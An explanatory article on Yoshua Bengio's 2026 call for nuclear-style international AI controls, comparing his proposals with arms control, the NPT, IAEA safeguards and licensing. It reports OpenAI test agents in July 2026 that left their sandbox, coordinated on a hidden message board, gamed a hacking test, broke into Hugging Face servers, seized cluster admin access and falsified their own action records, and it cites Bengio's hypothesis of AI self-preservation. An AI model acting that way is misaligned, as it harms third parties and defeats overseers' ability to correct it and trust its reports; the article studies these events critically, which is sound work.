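# Yoshua Bengio's September 2026 call for international controls on AI like those on nuclear arms

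## The AI incidents of 2026 and the tools of nuclear arms control

Arms control means agreements by which states that have a weapon limit its number, testing or use. The best-known examples are the nuclear treaties the United States signed with the Soviet Union, and later Russia, between 1972 and 2010. In a September 2026 interview with Agence France-Presse, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio compared artificial intelligence (AI) with nuclear weapons and called for international controls on it. People who argue about his proposal mostly take as known what AI systems did outside their developers' control in the summer of 2026 and how nuclear controls work. "Controls" covers several arrangements, which differ a good deal in whom they bind and how well they have lasted.

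### Frontier AI, agents and loss of control

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems built on them. "General-purpose" means that one model can draft a contract, write software and look for security holes in other people's software. A model consists of numbers, called model weights, which the developer sets through a long training process. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. Compute is the computing work used to train or run a model, counted in arithmetic operations.

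An AI agent is an AI program that takes actions by itself, such as running code or using websites, to finish a task. For example, an agent might buy a train ticket on the railway's website rather than just explain how to book one. Developers can start thousands of agents from a single model, each on its own task. They often test each agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that restricts what the agent's code can reach.

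Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The loss can be temporary, as when a company fails to notice for a week what its agents are doing. A permanent loss, in which nobody could ever switch the system off, would be much more serious.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent gets a piece of software with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string of data, called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone and without internet access. It ran them with weaker safeguards than its public products have, to see what the models were capable of.

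OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. Agents stuck on tasks like these found a way to leave messages for one another on a shared internal service. The fullest outside account of what followed is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Within a few hours of the first message on 8 July, more than 50 agents had joined the message board. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

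At first the agents mostly asked each other for help. Then they shared ways to cheat the test and began splitting the work into large joint projects. A single agent handed out roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. One of these projects grew into an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. By the afternoon of 11 July, about 700 agents were taking part. Without being told to, they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's internal messaging.

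METR inferred from the agents' written reasoning that they seemed to be attacking mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, and less to steal answers. The agents already had a way to produce the correct flags, but they had concluded from a published paper about the test that the scorer would also check how they got each flag, so they looked for a way around that check. OpenAI's version of the scorer had no such check, so the hundreds of agents that broke into another company's computers did not raise their scores by doing so.

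OpenAI's emphasis is slightly different. It cites the models' attempts to look up solutions online as a main cause, along with their persistence on tasks that seemed impossible and their tendency to adopt one another's goals. The two explanations are compatible, since the agents could have looked for solutions first and for how the scorer worked later. In both, the agents were trying to pass a test, and the harm came from how far they went to pass it. Some joined the attack even though they had noted in their reasoning that it was outside their task. One agent called the step "arguably unauthorized" and then returned to the goal.

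The agents also worked on falsifying the records of their own actions. METR found falsified steps in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale. Although that figure is low, these transcripts are a main source for finding out afterwards what an agent did.

OpenAI was slow to notice. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board. In early July, its security staff responded to an outage by rebuilding the shared service, which wiped the board. The people leading the response did not know what the board was. Testing resumed, and the agents set up a new one. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, the day agents gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. Staff connected the two events on 20 July, and the company disclosed its part in them on 21 July. It stopped the test runs and quarantined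 the weights of the model mainly responsible.

Whether this counts as loss of control depends on what the phrase means. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, described agents that had escaped OpenAI's control, and OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". For eleven days nobody corrected the agents, because nobody who could have done so understood what was happening. Once OpenAI understood, it could still shut the runs down. The attack on Hugging Face, however, faded on 12 July when a large share of the agents' runs ended, not through human vigilance. METR could not establish why so many runs ended then.

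The incident is strong evidence that agents under weak safeguards can cooperate in large numbers, attack a third party without being told to, and go unnoticed for more than a week. It is much weaker evidence about systems that people could not stop. The incident involved a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, but OpenAI expects many models from other developers, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon.

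The evidence has limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts, far too long for three people to read, so they used AI agents for much of the analysis, and METR describes these agents as often unreliable. The counts of agents and messages are therefore good approximations, and the account of the motive is an informed interpretation. OpenAI set the dates under investigation and had the right to remove non-public information, although METR reports that the company removed nothing important to the conclusions except where METR noted otherwise. METR took no fee but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models.

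METR was also there by invitation. It wrote that, while drafting, it had kept in mind the danger of discouraging other companies from letting outsiders in. Inspectors of civil nuclear plants have less need to worry about that, because the state has usually accepted inspection by treaty.

### Five tools that go by the name of nuclear controls

Someone who wants AI controlled "like nuclear weapons" might mean any of five existing kinds of nuclear control: caps on arsenals, a ban on new owners, inspections, hotlines between governments, or licensing.

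Caps on arsenals are arms control in the narrow sense, in which states that already have a weapon limit how much of it they keep. The Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group in Washington, traces the American and Russian agreements back to the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which began in November 1969. The later ones are called START, for Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty.

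| Agreement | Signed | Limits | Expired |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I Interim Agreement | May 1972 | Silos for long-range missiles: 1,054 American, 1,618 Soviet. Launch tubes on submarines: 710 American, 950 Soviet | October 1977 |
| START I | July 1991 | For each side, 1,600 missiles and bombers carrying at most 6,000 warheads | December 2009 |
| New START | April 2010 | For each side, 700 deployed missiles and bombers and 1,550 deployed warheads | February 2026 |

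SALT I, the first of these, was modest. It did not cover bombers or limit warheads, and it allowed the United States to increase its submarine missile tubes from 656 to 710. It slowed the arms race, but cuts came later, with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, under which the two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles, and with START I. Each side could check these cuts with its own satellites, as under SALT I, and now also through on-site inspections. START I added exchanges of missile-test data. Checking that the other parties to an agreement are keeping it is called verification.

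A cap between Washington and Moscow does not stop a third country from building a bomb. Non-proliferation rules are meant to stop a weapon or a dangerous technology from spreading to new holders. The main one for nuclear weapons is the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, which took effect in 1970 and now has 191 parties. The reason given in the preamble, in the United Nations' *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, is that the spread of nuclear weapons "would seriously enhance the danger of nuclear war".

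The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five states as nuclear powers: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. The other parties promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise, in Article VI, that the five will pursue disarmament. The treaty sets no date for this and no number of warheads, and states without nuclear weapons have complained about that for decades.

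The treaty has nevertheless done well at slowing the spread of nuclear weapons. According to a US Department of Energy booklet (2021), fewer than ten countries have them, and at least 15 others seriously considered building them and decided against it. It is impossible to say how many of those 15 the treaty itself held back, since alliances and cost also discouraged them.

States without nuclear arms promise under the NPT not to build them, and Article III requires these states to accept safeguards. These are the accounting and inspections by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that civil nuclear material does not go into weapons. The IAEA reports that its inspectors carried out 3,136 verifications in the field in 2023, which took 14,302 days. That year the agency also checked 26,000 seals on material and equipment, kept 1,376 surveillance cameras running and bought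 1,768 commercial satellite images. According to the IAEA, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force by 30 June 2025.

IAEA safeguards cover civil nuclear material, and the agency does not count warheads. The five recognised nuclear powers have accepted safeguards only voluntarily and only on civilian material and sites, as the Arms Control Association explains. India, Pakistan and Israel, which are outside the NPT, have placed particular civil facilities under safeguards. The most thorough nuclear inspections therefore fall on countries that do not have the bomb. Anyone who proposes "an IAEA for AI" has to decide whether it would inspect the countries leading in AI or everyone else.

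Crisis communication requires far less of governments. In June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up the hotline, a direct teleprinter line between their capitals. The agreement limited no weapons and required no inspections, at a time when the two governments could not agree on inspections for a complete ban on nuclear tests. *Arms Control Agreements*, an index from the Federation of American Scientists, lists the hotline agreements under risk reduction, along with agreements on incidents at sea and advance notice of missile launches. All of these agreements help prevent one side from mistaking an accident for an attack.

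In the AI debate, the counterpart to the hotline is an incident channel, an agreed line by which governments tell each other about dangerous AI events. The events of July show both the use and the limits of such a line. If the 700 agents had broken into a Chinese bank instead of Hugging Face, the Chinese government would have seen a large attack from American computers, and an explanation from Washington would have helped a great deal. But until 20 July, nobody in Washington or at OpenAI knew enough to give one.

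Safety licensing is a matter of national law and has little to do with rivalry between states. A licensed product or activity needs an authority's permission, which is given only after evidence of safety. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed private companies to own reactors if they held a federal licence, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has issued since 1975. The burden of proof is on the company to show that its reactor is safe. Other countries with nuclear power have set up their own regulators without needing a rival's consent.

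The attack on Hugging Face looks more like a reactor accident than a missile launch. A private company, in peacetime and with no hostile purpose, ran a risky test behind barriers that failed. Licensing directly addresses that kind of event, but caps on arsenals would do so only if competition between states or companies is why such tests go ahead with weak safeguards.

### The Baruch Plan of 1946

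Before any of these tools existed, the US government made a much more sweeping proposal, that no state should own the means of making atomic weapons. It was one of several proposals at the time. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), which studies the episode for its lessons about new technologies, lists seven between July 1944 and June 1946, beginning with those of the physicist Niels Bohr.

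The American plan began as a report from a committee under Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State. Its board of consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, followed the lead of the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. According to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the board proposed an Atomic Development Authority with a worldwide monopoly over most major areas of atomic energy. The authority would own the facilities, materials and processes that a bomb requires. This ownership was meant to replace much of the inspection that would otherwise be needed. If only the authority could run plants that make bomb material, the mere existence of such a plant under national control would be a violation, and inspectors would not have to judge what its operators intended.

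President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old adviser to several presidents, to present the plan. Baruch made one major change. The committee had deliberately left out enforcement to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union, but Baruch insisted on "immediate and certain" punishment for violations, which no member of the UN Security Council could veto. He presented the plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which states would first sign a convention banning atomic weapons and only then discuss how to ensure compliance. He also refused to give up the veto.

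The commission adopted the American proposals at the end of December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Peter Kihss, in a dispatch collected in *1946*, reported "a historic agreement on major principles", but the Soviet Union had not agreed and could veto the plan in the Security Council. By early 1947 the plan had failed.

The Department of Energy finds that the Soviets never meant to negotiate seriously and that American officials never considered concessions on the overall proposal. Papers from Stalin's archive slightly complicate the finding about the Soviets. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes how, in November 1946, the foreign minister Vyacheslav Molotov suggested adding permanent international inspection to the Soviet position, and Stalin approved. A scientific adviser had warned Molotov's side that its stance looked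 weak because it seemed to reject verification altogether. His addition placed the inspectors within the Security Council's system, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

This seems more like an attempt to win the argument in public than a change of aim. Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. The Wilson Center quotes Gromyko as saying forty years later that he had no doubt Stalin would have kept his bomb project going, and that Stalin expected Truman to keep the American weapons too.

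The quarrel about the veto reflected a deeper disagreement about the order in which each side would act. The United States had the bomb and would give it up in stages, as controls came into force. The Soviet Union, which had no bomb, would have had to open its territory and abandon its own programme while the Americans still had theirs. Neither government was willing to go first. Any plan for AI faces the same difficulty if one country is ahead and the others have to trust it to share or stop.

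### The state of the nuclear regime in 2026

The tools have aged unevenly. Safeguards still operate in nearly every country, while the caps between the two largest arsenals have gone.

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) counts nine nuclear-armed states in its 2026 yearbook: the five that the NPT recognises, plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) puts their combined inventory in January 2026 at about 12,187 warheads, of which 9,745 were in military stockpiles and 4,012 were on missiles or at bomber bases. Russia and the United States hold around 83% of the stockpiled weapons. China has about 620 warheads and is adding to them faster than any other state. The world total has fallen since the Cold War because Russia and the United States scrapped old warheads faster than states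 deployed new ones. SIPRI expects this trend to reverse in the coming years.

The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, a product of SALT, in 2002. It left the INF Treaty in 2019, after accusing Russia of building a missile that the treaty forbade. That left only New START. Russia suspended it in February 2023, according to the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia* (2026), and it expired on 5 February 2026. The same day, the Arms Control Association's *Joint Statement from High-Ranking Former Officials and Nuclear Experts Across the Globe* (2026) noted that the two countries had no bilateral nuclear arms control agreement for the first time in decades.

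Nothing has replaced it. In Arms Control Today's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, writes that President Trump turned down a Russian offer to go on respecting the treaty's central limits while the two sides worked out a successor. The US government wants a new agreement that includes China. The Chinese government replied in April, through its disarmament chief Sun Xiaobo, that it had no interest in letting the country with the largest arsenal shift its responsibilities onto others. (By SIPRI's figures China's stockpile is a small fraction of either of the other two.)

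On 19 November 2026 the presidents of all three countries met in Shenzhen and talked for 80 minutes about nuclear weapons and other subjects. They declared that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported no timetable for that dialogue and no plan for arms control talks. Kimball, a lifelong advocate of disarmament who would be hard to please, calls the meeting a missed opportunity, but he has a strong factual argument. The same three governments, with France and Britain, had already made the declaration in 2022, and a formal dialogue among the five since 2010 has produced no tangible results on disarmament.

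The NPT has fared better than the bilateral treaties, but not well. Its parties review it about every five years, and the conference that ended on 22 May 2026 was the third in a row to close without an agreed document. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, trace the failure largely to one sentence in the final draft, which declared that Iran can never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The American delegation insisted on keeping the sentence. Iran rejected it, and also objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded nuclear sites. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not put the text forward because there was no consensus.

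The treaty's legal obligations and inspections continue despite the failed review conference, as the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, pointed out afterwards. But the conference damaged the bargain behind the treaty. The five recognised nuclear powers, which could agree on little else, worked together to strip the draft of specific commitments to reduce their own arsenals. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), negotiators also dropped the first draft's passage on maintaining human control over nuclear weapons. The parties will hold their next review conference in 2031.

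## What Bengio said and what he asked for

Yoshua Bengio, 62, teaches computer science at the University of Montreal. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for work on deep neural networks, the technique behind today's AI models. He founded Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, and in 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit trying to build AI that stays under human control. He also co-chairs the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the United Nations set up to assess the evidence for governments. CBS News calls him the most cited scientist alive (*"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, 2026).

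Bengio has spent his career studying how models learn, so his account of why AI agents misbehave is quite credible. He has no comparable background in treaties, and his comments on them are much less specific.

### The AFP interview

Agence France-Presse (AFP) interviewed Bengio in Montreal on 15 September 2026, according to the photo caption in Boursorama's *"On perd le contrôle", met en garde le pionnier de l'IA* (2026), and published the story the next day. The English version, RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026), opens with the claim that humanity is "losing control" of AI and that the world needs "guardrails similar to nuclear arms controls".

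The phrase about arms controls is AFP's paraphrase. When AFP quotes Bengio on the subject, he calls AI "an international challenge, a bit like nuclear weapons are an international challenge", and says the world must govern AI's power through "institutions, treaties, and democratic safeguards". He was comparing AI and nuclear weapons as international problems, while AFP's paraphrase compares their solutions. That is a much stronger claim, because governments manage other international problems, such as air traffic and epidemics, without anything like a START treaty.

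Bengio probably asked for guardrails, and AFP probably inferred the comparison to arms control from his remark about nuclear weapons. The opening of AFP's French report, published in Le Nouvelliste as *IA : "on perd le contrôle", rencontré en garde le pionnier Yoshua Bengio* (2026), supports this reading. It puts *garde-fous* (guardrails) and *enjeu international* (international challenge) in quotation marks and doesn't mention arms control.

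The full English quotation makes the headline a little less straightforward. In it, Bengio says that companies have a reason for warning that AI is moving too fast and "that we're losing control", so he is attributing the warning to them. He plainly agrees with it. Six days before the interview, in *AI Is at a Turning Point*, an essay for Time, Bengio (2026) called the recent incidents "a real-world preview of what it looks like to lose control of AI". "Preview" seems about right for the July attack on Hugging Face, since OpenAI could still shut down its test runs in the end.

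Bengio described dangers of very different severity to AFP. He said AI agents might be able to breach any company's defences. They might also learn to form personal bonds with people and persuade them to act against the common interest, which would matter a great deal in a democracy. In the longer term, AI might no longer need humans to get things done in the physical world, and "one extreme could be the destruction of humanity". He added that shutting down a banking system would already be very serious. His case for controls therefore does not depend on human extinction, which is the focus of much of the public argument about him.

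Bengio said that society needs time to put the necessary arrangements in place, and that every company must comply with future restrictions, particularly the American companies that dominate the field. In AFP's account, he did not name a treaty to copy, an agency to run the system or any specific limit.

### The Security Council speech

Bengio set out his proposals more fully on 23 September, when he addressed the UN Security Council at a meeting on the summer's AI incidents. He published the text as *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* (2026). He began with the agents that had escaped their containment, cheated on their tasks and launched coordinated cyberattacks, and said a human who did the same would be committing crimes.

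Some people suspect that AI companies exaggerate the dangers of their products as marketing. Bengio told the Council that he understood the distrust but that "many independent experts" had validated the reports. The attack on Hugging Face is well documented, but "independent" is a slight overstatement in that case, because METR's account, the fullest from outside, depended on OpenAI's invitation.

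He listed three global threats:

1. catastrophic misuse, for example by terrorists;
2. concentration of power;
3. loss of control of AI.

Reducing one of these threats can worsen another. The obvious way to prevent misuse is to keep the most capable models away from most people, as non-proliferation rules keep bomb material away from most states. But if only a few licensed companies in one or two countries may hold such models, power becomes more concentrated. The NPT has the same problem, since its other members are still waiting for the five nuclear powers to disarm. Bengio's answer to concentration was "real global dialogue" and the principle that everyone should have a say in decisions that affect everyone, which is hard to disagree with but does not yet include a mechanism for giving people that say.

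His broadest demand was for a worldwide agreement that no company or state should build AI capable of large-scale harm. Read literally, that might already cover existing models, since agents that can break into dozens of another company's servers could presumably do large-scale harm elsewhere. In the next sentence of the speech, he proposed a more workable version, in which developers would have to show independent experts that a system is safe to train and, separately, safe to deploy.

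The part about training is the more unusual of the two and would matter more. OpenAI never meant to release the model behind the July attack, so a safety rule for products on the market would not have applied to it. The attack is a strong example of a danger that Bengio and Charlotte Stix, a researcher in AI governance, had warned about nine months earlier. *When it Comes to AI, What We Don't Know Can Hurt Us* (Bengio and Stix, 2025) argued that private development inside AI companies was a serious threat to society.

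Proving that a model is safe before training it is also very hard. Nobody can test a model that does not exist yet, so the evidence would have to concern the training method, the containment and the behaviour of earlier models. American nuclear law traditionally had two similar stages, a permit to build a reactor and then a licence to run it, but engineers can calculate from a reactor's design how it will behave. No one can do this for a frontier model, and Bengio told the Council that the companies "offer no convincing technical solutions" to the risks they admit.

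A strict version of his rule would therefore stop the training of new frontier models until somebody found a way to show that they were safe. Bengio did not call this a pause in the speech, but he did say that the companies could slow down if they chose. He was blunter two weeks later in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an essay for the news site Transformer, where he wrote that "no level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable" (Bengio, 2026). Nuclear regulators accept some risk, as long as a company shows that the chance of a serious accident is very small. An AI regulator who applied Bengio's sentence literally could hardly ever grant a licence.

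His other demands are more modest. He wants developers to monitor their systems and report all security incidents, and countries to share a reporting mechanism and a common definition of an AI incident. The definition matters because it determines what developers must report. If the rules had counted contact between supposedly isolated agents as an incident, OpenAI would have had to report the message board that one of its teams noticed in late May, and someone who understood its significance might have learned of it.

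Bengio also asked for frontier AI to be licensed, as medicine, aviation and nuclear energy are, and for compulsory liability insurance. The argument for insurance is that an insurer who has to pay for accidents will charge reckless companies more. This works well for ordinary accidents but worked less well for nuclear power, because private insurers would not cover the worst cases. In 1957 the US Congress capped what reactor owners could owe after an accident and had the government cover much of the remaining liability. If insurers also refused to cover catastrophic AI risks, legislators would have to choose between a de facto ban and a public subsidy. Bengio did not tell the Council which he would prefer.

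Near the end of the speech he added that science must be truly independent of the companies, that the companies must be accountable, and that countries must work together on technology that makes AI "safe by design, guaranteed by international agreements". He did not say who would issue the licences, who would inspect, or what would happen to a government that broke the rules. It would be unfair to judge a short speech as a draft treaty, but the Baruch Plan of 1946 did specify an authority and punishment for violators.

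### Bengio's demands and the nuclear tools

Bengio's demands match the five kinds of nuclear control unevenly.

| Demand in the speech | Nearest nuclear tool | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| No company or country develops AI that could cause large-scale harm | Ban on new owners | Partly. The NPT lets five states keep the bomb, and Bengio exempted nobody |
| Proof of safety before training and before deployment | Licensing | Well. The burden of proof is on the company, as with a reactor |
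| Incident reports with a common definition | Hotlines | Partly. Hotlines connect governments, and here companies would report too |
| Licences for frontier AI | Licensing | Well. Bengio named nuclear energy as a model |
| Compulsory liability insurance | Licensing | Well. Reactor owners must carry it |
| Scientific independence from companies | Inspections | Partly. Outsiders would check companies, whereas nuclear inspectors check what states declare |
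| Safety by design, guaranteed by international agreements | Inspections | Poorly. Agreements could use inspectors, but nuclear inspectors check where material goes and do not certify that a design is safe |

Three of Bengio's seven demands are ordinary licensing, of the kind governments apply to power stations and drug companies. None is a cap like those on nuclear arsenals. He did not propose a maximum number of models or chips, or a compute threshold (an amount of computing work above which a legal duty or ban applies). The only nuclear example in the speech is nuclear energy, even though AFP had linked him with arms control the week before.

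Incident reporting also has a good civil precedent. In September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl accident, governments adopted a convention that obliges them to notify one another of nuclear accidents that could affect other countries. They agreed to this during the Cold War, largely because it required little of them and they had just seen the harm that could follow when a country didn't report an accident. The convention seems a closer model for Bengio's proposal than the 1963 hotline, which was meant for military crises.

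Unlike arms control, civil licensing does not need a rival's agreement. The United States could pass a law to license its own AI companies whatever China did, and Canada could require insurance next year. Much of what Bengio wants is therefore easier to get than the nuclear comparison suggests. The first and last demands in the table, a universal ban on dangerous systems and an international guarantee of safety, are hard because they require governments that distrust one another to accept limits and check whether the others are keeping them.

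### Safety by design and LawZero

"Safe by design" was the least familiar idea in the speech. Bengio had laid the groundwork for it in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, posted on his website on 11 September. In it, he traces these behaviours to the way companies train their models. A model first learns to imitate an enormous amount of human writing. It then goes through reinforcement learning, trial and error that makes behaviour more likely if it is judged good and less likely if it is judged bad. At this stage the model learns to solve problems with checkable answers, to use tools to finish tasks, and to behave in ways that human raters approve of.

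Bengio hypothesises that the finished system acts as if it were still collecting those rewards. It searches for actions likely to achieve its goal, and larger models trained for longer search more effectively. Staying in operation and gaining control over its surroundings are useful for almost any goal, so a capable goal-seeking system may tend towards both without being asked. Raters can also reward the wrong thing, since people are open to flattery and do not see everything a model does. On this account, misbehaviour could become more severe as models improve, unless developers change the principles they use to train them. Bengio says that words like "seek" are shorthand for a mechanism and imply nothing about consciousness.

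The July attack supports part of this. Breaking into another company to learn how a test's scorer works looks a lot like pursuing a reward to an unreasonable extreme. *Un des pionniers de l'IA dit qu'il est temps de «se réveiller»* (Van Dyk, 2026) reports a television interview in which Bengio gave the same explanation, that the agents sacrificed other goals, such as behaving well and staying in their containment, to finish their task. The attack is much weaker evidence for the claim about self-preservation, because the agents' written reasoning mostly concerned the test.

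If Bengio is right about the cause, better sandboxes would help for a while but would not be enough. Through LawZero, he is trying to build a different kind of system, called Scientist AI. LawZero launched in June 2025 with $30 million from donors including the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy, according to the business magazine Fortune (2025). Canada and Germany added 300 million Canadian dollars in September 2026. Current models typically give definitive answers, but Scientist AI is meant to give the probability that an answer is correct. Bengio said it would have a "sense of humility" (Fortune, 2025). Its main use would be as a guardrail. Before an agent acted, Scientist AI would estimate how likely the action was to do harm and block it if the risk was too high.

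In January 2026 LawZero announced a board to oversee this work. Maria Eitel, founder of the Nike Foundation, chairs it, and its members include Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. According to Fortune (2026), the board is meant to help Bengio develop AI as a "global public good", something that benefits every country and that no company should own.

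Bengio was therefore asking the Security Council to guarantee, by international agreement, the kind of technology his own organisation, LawZero, is trying to build. There is little reason to doubt his sincerity, since LawZero has no shareholders and he was warning about AI well before LawZero existed. Still, a rule requiring safety by design would make LawZero much more important.

The more serious difficulty is that the technology is unproven. Critics of Scientist AI doubt that its guarantees would hold and suspect companies will be far ahead by the time it is ready. Bengio is confident about the approach, but he wrote in Transformer that LawZero lacks time and people. Until Scientist AI or a competing method works on frontier models, an international agreement would have no safe design to guarantee. It could only hold back unsafe ones, which would again mean a pause.

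### The argument and its opponents

Bengio did not lay out his case as a formal argument. It is possible to put it into four steps, though, most of which come from the opening minutes of the speech:

1. The danger crosses borders.
2. No state can contain it alone.
3. The race to build more powerful AI is a choice, so people can end it.
4. Governments should therefore adopt binding common rules.

All of this assumes that the danger is real, which some opponents dispute. President Trump dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes" the day before Bengio spoke to AFP, according to RTL Today. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio, also doubts that today's systems are dangerous in the way Bengio fears. The July attack makes this position harder to defend, at least about agents that attack computers. Doubts that AI might destroy humanity are easier to defend, because the attack is only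 indirect evidence of that risk.

Hardly anyone disputes the first step of the argument, that AI risks cross borders. Agents with internet access can reach a server in another country as easily as a local one, and stolen model weights can cross a border in a few hours.

The second step is more open to attack. Somebody who trusts national laws and good computer security could point out that the leading companies are mostly American, as Bengio stressed to AFP, and argue that one government could license them all. Bengio would presumably reply that other developers will probably catch up soon, as OpenAI expects, and that an American licence would not bind a company in Shanghai or somebody running downloaded weights at home. That seems right, but it makes the second step a claim more about the near future than about the present, and national licensing could do quite a lot in the meantime.

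Most of the disagreement is about the AI race. Many people inside AI companies, and many officials who worry about China, believe the race will continue whatever they do, so the most responsible course is to win it. In the Transformer essay, Bengio quotes Jacob Coxon, who had recently left Anthropic, on an "atmosphere of almost resignation" among its staff. Bengio also describes the geopolitical version of the argument, which is that China must not be the first to reach recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build better ones still. He rejects it, arguing that neither the US nor China, and none of the companies, is prepared to build such AI safely.

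This is a good reply to people who want to win, because coming first is not worth much if nobody can control the resulting system. It is a weaker reply to people who say they cannot stop. A company that slows down alone loses customers and staff to its competitors, who build the dangerous system anyway, perhaps a few months later. The companies could choose together to stop racing, but it is much less clear that any one of them has that choice.

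Bengio seems to partly accept this. He told the Council that the companies could slow down but immediately added that "we shouldn't count on it", and in October he acknowledged that their chief executives face pressure from shareholders and competitors. This concession supports the fourth step, because common rules let a group do what no member will do alone. A legislature can impose such rules on companies within its country, but nobody can impose them on governments, so governments end up in the same position as the companies.

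In October, Bengio recalled the Baruch Plan and wrote that it was "undone by a race that neither side would step out of first". This is a fair summary, though it leaves out that neither government seriously tried to compromise. Bengio used the story to show that the world faces a similar choice again, but a sceptic could cite it as evidence that governments may fully understand a shared danger, discuss it at the UN for months, and race anyway.

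Other opponents accept that the danger is shared but still reject Bengio's conclusion. In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, announced a dialogue with China on "superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. The Yeshiva World's *"NO ILLUSIONS": Bessent Unveils New U.S.-China Channel On "Superintelligence"* (2026) reports that the dialogue is meant to guard against shared dangers but that Bessent would not slow America's AI race. His position is harder for Bengio to counter than Trump's, because more evidence of danger would not necessarily change it.

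### How his position developed

Bengio came to these views fairly late. In the October essay he admits that for years he played down colleagues' warnings because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He changed his mind after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and he saw that the field was much further along than he had assumed.

In March 2023 Bengio signed an open letter that asked AI companies to pause the training of their most powerful models for six months. That May he signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In July he testified to a US Senate subcommittee, as did Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Bengio asked for research on safety and on defences against rogue AI, and for national and international regulation that went beyond voluntary guidelines,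 though he only outlined the international part.

In 2024 he concentrated on more ordinary law. Research Money's *AI development is like speeding in a car on a twisty mountain road* reports a conference talk in which he asked governments for transparency and liability. He saw both as strengths of SB 1047, a Californian bill on frontier AI that Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed that September. He also warned that a major AI accident, like the accidents at nuclear power plants, could turn the public against the technology and hurt business. He has used the nuclear comparison to make different points about AI, including the size of the risk in the 2023 statement, industrial accidents in 2024, and the need for countries to act together in the AFP interview. His image of a car in fog has changed less, and he used it again at the Security Council with his children and grandson as passengers.

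In *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, Bengio (2025) named three threats: destructive chaos caused by weak actors, concentration of power among strong ones, and loss of control to rogue AIs. He listed the same three, in the same order, in his UN speech to the Council nine months later. He also argued in the essay that countries should manage the most advanced AI as a global public good. In October 2025 he joined a public call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, which goes further than anything he asked for in the AFP interview.

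The International AI Safety Report, a review of the scientific evidence that Bengio chairs, came out in early 2026 without specific policy recommendations. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio: 'The ball is in policymakers' hands'* (2026), he said that AI was still advancing much faster than people's ability to manage its risks. As an example, he cited a cyberattack in which hackers, allegedly backed by the Chinese state, had used one of Anthropic's products. He hoped governments would discuss the report at a summit in India in February but did not expect big announcements. Around the same time, Fortune described him as noticeably more optimistic after a period when he had felt "desperate".

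The October essay helps explain how both moods could be genuine. Two weeks after asking the Security Council for licences and international agreements, Bengio wrote that he did not believe the world was on track to get enough regulation in time, even with the companies asking for it. Yet he had "never been more confident" about the engineering path to AI that remains under human control. He addressed the essay to researchers at the leading companies and asked those who put safety first to leave, and perhaps join LawZero or a similar group. This is an odd sequel to the speech, because if treaties are unlikely to arrive in time, a small non-profit has to catch up with some of the richest companies in the world while they continue to race.

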